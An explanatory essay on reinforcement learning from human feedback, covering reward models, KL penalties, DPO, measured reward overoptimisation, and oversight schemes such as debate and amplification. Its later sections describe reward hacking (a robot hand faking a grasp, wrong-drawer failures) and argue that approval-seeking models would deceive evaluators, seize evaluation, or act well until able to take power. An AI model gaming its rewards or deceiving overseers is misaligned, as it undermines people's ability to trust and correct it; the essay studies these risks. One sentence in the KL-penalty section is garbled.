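# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what it was meant to capture, and the case for it as safety research

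## How a language model is trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and pick the best. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives each output a score. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then adjusts the first model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Researchers had trained agents on human ratings before, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard form, on simulated robots and Atari games. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models.

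People make three separate claims for RLHF and often confuse them. The first is that preferences between outputs can convey a goal that nobody knows how to write down. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is hard to write a formula over the robot's sensor readings that is high exactly when the egg comes out well, but most people could watch two attempts and say which went better. The second claim is that developing the method served long-term safety, as a first step towards overseeing systems more capable than their overseers. Christiano and colleagues took a related but more cautious view in their 2017 paper. They thought that communicating people's actual objectives to AI agents would be a significant step towards addressing worries about misaligned systems. The third claim, which chatbot users are most likely to encounter, is that RLHF makes products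 accurate, helpful and safe. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they described their aim as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless.

Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others. Comparisons might convey a goal very efficiently, but if that goal is to sound convincing to a hurried contractor, the product would be no more accurate. The method could be worth developing for what researchers can learn from its failures, even if the products disappointed. A pleasant, useful chatbot is little evidence that the method can be used to oversee a system whose work nobody can check. Casper and colleagues make part of this distinction when they separate RLHF as a technique for studying alignment from RLHF as a practical method for deployed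 systems. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, thinks the practice of making models effective has drifted from the motivation of aligning them with human preferences.

### From raw text to a reward score

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The result, a base model, can continue almost any document. But the people who wrote those documents had widely varying aims and skill, and the model has learned to continue the bad documents too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half of people hold, but that nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. The later stages of training are meant to select, from everything the model could write, what people want it to write.

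The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge outputs. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.

The next stage collects comparisons rather than more written examples, mostly because judging answers is easier than writing them. Lambert points out that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields many comparisons, from six pairs for four answers to 36 for nine. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had earlier asked people to pick the best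 of four answers, after finding that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores.

The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. It reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. To get numbers out of comparisons, trainers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If answer A has reward r_A and answer B has reward r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

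When the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 1/(1 + 0.14), or 88%. Each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair of answers, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13. A tie gives a loss of 0.69, and scoring the preferred answer 2 points lower gives about 2.13, so confident mistakes have a large effect on the adjustment.

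Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every score for a given prompt changes none of them. A reward therefore shows only how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt. When both answers are bad, the less bad one is still preferred, and the comparison doesn't record that both were bad. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations.

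The formula also implies that raters almost never err when the gap is large. At a gap of 5, the worse answer should win less than 1% of the time. But people lose attention whatever the gap, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random. Even with a good fit, the scores are a fairly rough guide. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose judgements had not been used in the fitting, and the models predicted 69.6% of their choices. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another, about 73%.

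### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

The last stage needs prompts but no new human labels (InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts). The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that score well, and the cycle repeats.

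If that were all, the policy would move to wherever the scores are highest, including places where the scores are wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)

The reward model is trained mostly on answers like those of the starting model, which is usually the supervised fine-tuned one, and its scores for very different text are little better than guesses. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty from the objective for departing from the starting model. The penalty on an answer is proportional to the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3 times a coefficient the trainers choose. The average of this logarithm over the answers of the model being trained is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from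 another.

Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to preserve variety in the outputs and, in one task, to help define the goal. Raters in that task judged only the style of a story's continuation, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. They also collected fresh comparisons as the policy changed and refitted the reward model on them. This made little difference for style, but for summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time.

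In the ideal case, where training finds the best possible policy, the effect of the penalty has an exact form. Let beta stand for optimisation pressure, so that a larger beta means a stronger push towards high reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximise as

average reward − (1/beta) × KL divergence from the starting model

and the policy that maximises it satisfies

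new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(beta × reward)

Here the base probability is the answer's probability under the starting model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the formula omits the division that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If p0 is the base probability of an answer, p is the new one and r is its reward, then multiplying the objective by beta gives the average, under p, of beta × r − log(p/p0). This equals minus the average of log(p / (p0 × exp(beta × r))), which, apart from a constant, is minus the KL divergence between p and the reweighted distribution in the formula. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best p is the reweighted distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents the same result as an update of beliefs, with the starting model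 as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The good one has a base probability of 20%, the other has 80%, and the good one's reward is 2 higher. Only the difference in reward matters, so the other answer's reward can be set to 0. At beta = 1, the good answer has weight 0.2 × exp(2) = 1.48 and the other has weight 0.8, so the good answer's new probability is 1.48/2.28, or about 65%. At beta = 2, the good answer's weight is 0.2 × exp(4) = 10.9 and its probability is about 93%.

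The reward in this formula is the learned score, whatever that score tracks. If the raters' judgements had put the bad answer 2 points ahead, the same arithmetic would lower the good answer's probability from 20% to about 3% at beta = 1 and below 1% at beta = 2. The starting model's probabilities also matter. An answer with a base probability of one in a million needs a lead of nearly 14 points at beta = 1 to become as likely as its rivals, and an answer that the starting model could never give stays at zero.

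Real training only approximates this. Shapira and colleagues note that algorithms such as PPO come close when they run near convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Another method, best-of-N, uses a reward model without training the language model further. It draws N answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. In the two-answer example, five draws would return the good answer 67% of the time and twelve draws 93%, roughly matching beta = 1 and beta = 2.

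Many papers use beta for the inverse of what it means in Shapira and colleagues' notation. Rafailov, Ziegler, Ouyang and their colleagues multiply the penalty by beta, so a larger beta keeps the model closer to its starting point and the formula contains exp(reward/beta). A beta of 2 in Shapira's notation is 0.5 in theirs.

### Direct preference optimisation, AI feedback and verifiable rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the comparisons but drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues solved the exponential formula for the reward. If training raises the probability of answer A by a larger factor than that of answer B, A has the higher implicit reward. The reward gap is the logarithm of the ratio of A's factor to B's, divided by beta. Putting that gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the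 starting model, so the policy can train directly on stored comparisons. In theory, the optimum is the same as for RLHF. In its basic form, though, DPO lacks the cycle in which the policy writes new answers and a reward model scores them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with much simpler implementation and more stable training.

With AI feedback, a language model compares the answers instead of people, typically using a written rubric. The remaining steps can stay the same. People still influence the training through the rubric.

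Verifiable rewards replace human judgement with an automatic check, such as a unit test for code or a proof checker for mathematics. According to Shapira and colleagues, a verifier that rewards wrong answers has a specification error, whereas a reward model that scores them highly may be reproducing its raters' preferences faithfully. Lambert describes preferences as what trainers use when there is no right answer, as with two poems or two tones of voice. Developers can also combine the approaches by checking two mathematical solutions automatically and recording the correct one as "preferred".

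Developers of 2026 models disclose little about how they combine these signals. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its types of training text, so preferences still play a part, but it does not specify whether people or AI systems supplied them. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by a human rater, an AI judge or an automatic test. Neither statement mentions DPO or gives the share of each kind of signal. Lambert criticizes the whole industry for keeping its RLHF closed, because outsiders then cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its raters received.

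## Goals that people can recognise but cannot write down

A person can convey a goal to a machine in three ways. The first is to specify it, which in reinforcement learning means writing a reward function. This is a formula that turns the machine's observations and actions into a number that is high when things go well. The second is to demonstrate the task, so that the machine can either imitate the person or infer what they were trying to achieve. The third is to watch the machine's attempts and pick out the better ones. Someone who can neither write the reward function nor do the task may still recognise success in this way.

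People often have some of these abilities without the others. Christiano and colleagues used cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. Nearly anyone can clean a table, but a formula for a clean table can only use what the robot's sensors register. If it rewards the absence of visible crumbs, the robot can earn the reward by brushing them onto the floor or pointing its camera at the wall. Scrambling an egg is hard to demonstrate to a robot, because a cook's hand movements are of limited use to a robot with a very different body. The extreme case is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot that consists of a single jointed leg. Nobody has a body like that, but people can easily judge its attempts.

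A machine that only imitates demonstrations also cannot do much better than the person who gives them, and that person has to know how to do the task, as Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. A judge only has to assess the outcome, so Christiano and colleagues aimed at "tasks for which we can only recognize the desired behavior", whether or not anyone could demonstrate it.

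### The argument of 2017

Their paper doesn't set out its argument as a list, but it seems to need five premises:

1. Many important goals are too complex or too vague for anyone to write as a reward function.
2. A simple stand-in for such a goal goes wrong when training pushes hard on it, because the machine finds ways to score well without doing what people wanted.
3. People can still recognise success.
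4. Their comparisons are cheap enough, and informative enough, for a model to learn a reward from them.
5. The learned reward keeps tracking what people want while training pushes the policy to maximise it.

The premise about simple stand-ins raises a problem for the last premise. A learned reward is also a stand-in, so the argument works only if learned rewards stay closer to the intended goal during training than written ones do. But the 2017 experiments mainly examined how much human feedback training requires, and their evidence is strongest on that question.

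The main obstacle had been the human time needed to give feedback. A reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can rate all of it. In TAMER, a framework from 2009, Knox and Stone fitted a reward to a trainer's feedback, but for much simpler tasks that a machine could learn quickly. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) used comparisons between stretches of behaviour, but with a simulated judge instead of a person. They also assumed that the reward measured how close the behaviour came to some unknown target policy. The closest earlier work was by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), who learned a reward from comparisons and then optimised it. Their problems were small, and they built the reward from hand-coded features, so a person still had to write down everything that might matter.

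Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-coded features with a neural network and showed people clips of 1 to 2 seconds instead of whole attempts. Contractors typically took 3 to 5 seconds per judgement, so a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, put the share at about 0.1%. For an Atari game, 5,000 judgements would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

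The researchers hid the true reward from the agents and used it to measure the results. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward, the agents did slightly better than agents trained directly on the true reward. The researchers suspected that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success. On most tasks, feedback from real people was between half as efficient and just as efficient as feedback from the program.

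The method did less well on the seven Atari games. With the program as judge, the agents did nearly as well as with ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, but worse on Space Invaders and Breakout. With human judges, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike and colleagues wrote that the method failed outright on Qbert and Breakout, a harsher assessment than the one in the paper. But on Enduro, a racing game in which an agent trying moves at random rarely overtakes anyone, training on human feedback worked better than the same kind of training on the game's score. The human judges had rewarded any progress towards passing a car.

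These benchmarks are limited evidence for the main argument because all of them already had a written reward. The contractors also worked from written instructions, which for the walking robots specified which joint should move to the right and how to break ties. The results show that comparisons can convey a goal, but they don't show that this works for goals nobody can write down.

Three further experiments came closer to that. Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and assessed the results by eye.

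Even the backflip could be specified with a formula. In OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Ray printed a reward function that multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a bonus for height and a few smaller terms. It took them two hours to write and it worked, but the flip was much less elegant than the one trained from human feedback. Comparisons were therefore faster than writing a formula and gave a better result. That is useful, but it does not show that comparisons can convey a goal that no formula could, and none of these experiments included a task like scrambling an egg.

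Recognition has another limit, which is that somebody or something has to produce an attempt worth recognising. Ibarz and colleagues tested nine Atari games, including some that need a lot of exploration. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress at all. An agent that acts at random in these games almost never does anything good, so the judge only ever chooses between useless clips. When the agent started from human demonstrations, it learned to play Montezuma's Revenge, and across the games demonstrations typically halved the human time needed for a given level of performance. Comparisons are also a slow channel, by their estimate a few hundred bits per hour from each person. Recognising is easier than demonstrating, but a demonstration conveys far more at once. (A pretrained language model already produces many decent attempts, so this matters less for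 chatbots.)

### How learned rewards fail under training

In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start and didn't update the reward model afterwards. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the two sides hit the ball back and forth indefinitely. Leike and colleagues attributed this to the agent reaching situations on which nobody had given feedback, where some of the reward model's estimates were too high. The KL penalty is meant to limit the same problem in language models. The remedy in 2017 was to keep asking people for comparisons while the agent learned.

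In another failure from the same project, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. More comparisons would not have helped, because the reward model correctly predicted people's judgement and that judgement was wrong. In Pong, by contrast, the reward model mispredicted what people would have preferred. Better data or gentler training can address errors in the reward model, but errors in human judgement require better evaluation.

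*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the kind of failure seen in Pong. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of people, to label 100,000 comparisons between answers to ordinary instructions. They then fitted smaller reward models to those labels, trained language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the gold model. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

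The curves had a simple form. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. The gain in gold score was close to

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. (The paper writes them as alpha and beta, but this beta has nothing to do with optimisation pressure.) The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the trouble grows. To take made-up values for best-of-N, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25. That corresponds to drawing about 1,400 answers and keeping the best. By d = 5 the gain is back to zero. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after looking at up to 1,000 draws, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

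Part of this is unavoidable with any noisy measure. Suppose the learned score equals the true score plus independent noise that varies just as much, and that both follow a normal distribution. Picking answers for a high learned score then selects for noise as much as for quality, and each extra point of learned score brings, on average, half a point of real improvement. But the true score would never go down. The gold score did go down, so Gao and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to errors the reward model makes on unfamiliar text. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model could keep preferring length well past the point where it helps.

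Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Larger policies did not overoptimise more. In this set-up, the KL penalty only stopped training earlier on the same curve, without leading to a better one, though this could depend on the settings. The experiment leaves out the robot-hand problem because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

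### What later work has found

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula above also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across methods and model sizes, and notes that in these direct methods it can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

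The 2017 remedy of collecting fresh comparisons helps up to a point. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling the latest policy's answers, refitting the reward model and training again. Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds, and pooling the comparisons from all of them worked best. With most variants, though, the gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every variant. Gao and colleagues had calculated roughly this pattern from their own formula. If a fixed distance d is split into k rounds, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four.

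Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how hard one can push for a given amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

They derive the law by treating the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a normal distribution. The best of n such draws lies at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and comparisons only help a policy choose among answers they carry information about. Once K passes log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the policy can learn nothing more from the data, and further optimisation only exploits errors. The law closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. This is discouraging for anyone hoping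 to solve the problem with more labels, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

In practice, developers limit how far they optimise against the learned reward, and with a KL penalty the result can be a plateau instead of a collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with a standard penalty and used two large reward models as the gold standard. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. In one run, the gold reward levelled off at step 370 of 600 while the learned reward kept climbing. The gold reward clearly fell only when they cut the penalty to a fifth of its standard value, and the fall was less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

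A flat average can still hide large changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared two reward models, one built on the Qwen language model and the other on Llama, that were equally accurate on held-out comparisons, at about 80%. They then asked policies trained against each one about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Policies trained against the Qwen-based reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before the training. Policies trained against the Llama-based one invented much less, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually while explaining how to look up the answer. A developer could not have predicted either fault from the reward models' accuracy.

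Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found something similar with robots, in a case where no human judge would have been confused. They trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores camera images of a robot's attempt against an instruction. The policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward instead came from the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. On a physical robot, training with Robometer nearly tripled wrong-drawer failures, from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

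The exponential formula from the previous section explains why. An outcome becomes more common if it earns more reward than the outcomes it displaces, even if it isn't the best available. Most of the robot's early failures achieved nothing and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored nearly as well as success, so training replaced useless attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. In a pairwise test, Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. A developer who checked only the overall accuracy and the rising success rate would not have noticed the problem.

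This failure was at least predictable. On a second task, stacking cubes, Luo and colleagues used the untrained policy's attempts to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. Wrong-cube stacks rose only in that arrangement, from 20% to 69%. The researchers could also repair the reward without new labels. When they rescored each attempt on images in which the objects that the instruction didn't name were back in their original places, the extra wrong-drawer failures disappeared.

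### The dispute over the reward button

Some alignment researchers don't accept that RLHF made any progress on specifying goals. They see it as ordinary reinforcement learning with a person pressing a reward button, which is about the oldest idea in the field and is how people train animals. They say the hard part is deciding when to press the button, and RLHF leaves that open. In practice, a contractor has often made that decision after about a minute's thought. These critics add that human approval was a standard example of a bad goal long before 2017. A powerful system rewarded for making people smile might fill the world with pictures of smiling faces, and they doubt that a contractor's click carries more information about what people want than a smile does.

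Defenders reply that learned rewards should be compared with the rewards people were actually using, which were game scores, hand-written formulas, and general-purpose signals such as a bonus for curiosity. Outside narrow domains, none of these could be optimised much before producing something unwanted. A reward learned from judgements over a wide range of behaviour can be optimised further, and each new batch of comparisons allows a little more optimisation. On this view, a method counts as progress if it withstands enough optimisation for the job, which for many defenders includes helping to build better forms of oversight.

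The critics are right about the history, and Christiano and colleagues said themselves that others had tried the basic approach before. Their contribution was to reduce the human input it needed, by their estimate by a factor of about a thousand, using a learned reward model. But this reduction comes from replacing the person with a prediction of the person, which also leads to the kind of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. A person pressing a reward button would have stopped rewarding the endless Pong rally fairly soon, though the robot hand would still have fooled them.

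The defenders' claim that learned rewards withstand more optimisation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The better-looking backflip supports it, and Enduro does to some extent. The drawer experiment is evidence against it, because a plain check on whether the right drawer was open beat both of the learned rewards that the researchers tried on that policy. This doesn't undermine the 2017 argument, which was about goals for which no such check exists. But in none of these experiments did researchers optimise a written reward and a learned reward equally hard for the same hard-to-write goal and record where each one failed. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much optimisation future systems will involve. If it is far more than today's, the logarithm in Aouad and colleagues' law suggests that extra comparisons alone won't be enough.

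The method may also not produce a specification at all. A written reward function can be handed to a new agent, which should then learn the same task. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tried this with learned rewards. They trained a simulated running robot alongside a reward model, froze the reward model, and used it to train a new robot from scratch. The longer the first robot had practised between rounds of comparisons, the better it ran and the worse the second one did. This is probably because a well-practised robot supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about which bad attempts are slightly better than others, which is what a beginner needs. In one simpler environment, averaging five reward models removed the problem. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method with this weakness really learns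 a policy, with the reward model as a useful aid, rather than a reward function. That may be adequate for someone who only wants a robot that can run or a chatbot that answers well, but it falls well short of having the goal written down.

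## The original safety case

Several researchers who developed RLHF were working on long-term safety, and they did not expect its simple form to keep very capable systems safe. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, described the danger in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. He calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what people want. He imagined a world in which machines do almost all the important thinking, as if there were ten bad employees for every human being, and people have no easy way to take the work back. The simple form of RLHF, in which contractors pick the better of two answers, can't do much to prevent this. The main argument for building RLHF anyway was that better methods would need it.

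RLHF's developers thought that training a model on human evaluations was a simpler and more promising alignment strategy than defining human values formally or building in some safe property, such as having little impact on the world. People, perhaps with help from AI systems, rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and training makes the highly rated actions more likely. The developers expected problems, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a model might behave well only until it no longer had to. Many of the remedies they had in mind changed who or what did the evaluating, but the model would still have to learn from judgements that are slow and expensive to collect.

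Before 2017, many researchers doubted that learning from human feedback was practical, so they had little reason to study its subtler flaws. The 2017 experiments weakened that objection by reducing the human time required, and they provided a working component for more elaborate schemes.

Another premise is that it is hard to interest engineers in fixing a speculative failure of RLHF when nobody has RLHF running and the models they use misbehave in much plainer ways. With a running system, researchers can see which predicted failures actually happen and build skills by working on it. Sceptics often dismiss ambitious alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. The developers replied that some are hardly more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants for the raters, and that small steps and testing solve most problems of this kind. Their own schedule suggests some caution. They had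 hoped to have the method working on language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of a stronger scheme by the end of that year, but both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

Other safety researchers agree that the stronger schemes needed human feedback to work first, but they add that it was better than training only on automatic rewards, such as game scores or proved theorems, and hoping that a clever enough system would turn out helpful. The work was partly an attempt to change habits at AI companies. It also gave researchers a realistic baseline, since a new alignment scheme should count as an improvement only if it beats human feedback. Unlike the main argument, these two motives make sense even if none of the stronger schemes ever works. By 2022, safety researchers who accepted all of this were already saying that the field shouldn't spend much more effort refining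 plain human feedback.

### Unaided and assisted overseers

People arguing over whether RLHF is "an alignment strategy" often confuse two uses of the name. In the narrow sense, developers train a powerful system on unaided people's judgements of its outputs. Most safety researchers who defend the early work think this would probably go badly, and regard it as what a company would do if it made little effort. In the broad sense, RLHF means fine-tuning a pretrained model on the evaluations of any overseer, who may have AI assistants, software tools and plenty of time. This is more a part of an alignment strategy than a strategy in itself. Someone can consistently think that the narrow version will probably fail and that most good plans will include the broad one.

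The narrow version has two kinds of problem. Oversight problems arise when the overseer can't judge an action correctly. An overseer who doesn't know whether an action is good can't give feedback that selects good actions, and one who is confidently wrong rewards the model for deceiving them. Catastrophe problems would remain even if every evaluation were correct. A model could behave well during training and long afterwards, then act against people once it had a good chance of seizing power. It would have earned high scores until then, and a low score for the final action would come too late.

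Training on mistaken evaluations also favours models that seek approval over models that do the right thing, provided they are capable enough to predict what the evaluators will approve. Suppose the evaluators misjudge 5 tasks in every 100. A model that always does the right thing loses approval on those 5. A model that does whatever it predicts the evaluators will approve wins approval on all 100, and on the other 95 it behaves just like the honest model. If the developers discover and correct 2 of the 5 mistakes, the approval-seeking model does the right thing on those 2 and still scores higher on the remaining 3. It would also have a reason to take control of the evaluation if it could, since that is the surest way to get high scores, so an oversight problem can lead to a catastrophe. This argument is about what training rewards, and training doesn't always find the policy with the highest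 reward. A model that learned early to behave honestly might continue to do so if the mistakes were rare.

### Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling

Three well-known schemes try to solve the oversight problems by giving the overseer help from the models themselves. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed one of them, iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. At the start the model's answers are random and the person does all the work, but as the model improves, the person and the copies can answer harder questions together, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the model eventually approximates what an enormous team of copies of that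 person would have said.

Their main example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. Nobody can reliably tell at a glance which is better, and waiting to see how they turn out could take ten years. With amplification, the person asks copies of the model which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person decides how to weigh the answers, and the model is meant to learn those value judgements along with the facts. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one.

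*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the version in which the model imitates the team's answers "imitative amplification". Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications developers would instead learn a reward function from the team and train the model to maximise it. That would be RLHF with the whole team as the rater.

They tested the imitative version on five toy problems. In one, the model was given a fixed shuffle of 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after the shuffle was repeated many times. To find its position after 32 shuffles, the team asks where it is after 16, and then where an item in that position is after 16 more. On all five problems the model learned nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training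 needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the person was replaced by a hand-written program that split every question correctly. The experiment shows that the training cycle can be stable without an outside measure of success, but it doesn't show whether people can divide up real problems like the transport one.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using competition instead of delegation. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The copies are trained to win. After training, users can take the model's answer without holding a debate. The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

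One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose Alice says there are 173. The judge can't count them all, so Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 173. At least one count is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After ten halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Thirty halvings would be enough for a range of a billion numbers. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

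In complexity theory, directly judging answers corresponds to the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. With perfect players, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and is thought to be far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, because people are not algorithms and trained models don't play perfectly. People also don't have time to judge every debate, so a reward model trained on human verdicts, as in the 2017 RLHF paper, would judge most of them.

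Their own experiment used images instead of language and involved no people. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if it didn't.

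*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theory also had a gap, because the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. Under the paper's revised rules, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. Later work concentrates on obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol with worst-case guarantees, but only for problems that are stable enough, roughly meaning that small errors along the way don't change the answer.

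Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and others proposed in 2018, uses RLHF at every level. Developers first train assistants on tasks that people can judge, then use those assistants to help people judge harder tasks. For example, reading a 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours at 250 words a minute, which is far too long for judging one summary. If the novel has 30 chapters, each takes about 13 minutes to read, so people can compare two summaries of a chapter directly, and developers can use RLHF on those comparisons to train a model to summarise chapters. To compare two summaries of the whole book, an evaluator reads the model's 200-word summaries of the 30 chapters, which takes 24 minutes. Developers then use RLHF on these comparisons to train a model to summarise books.

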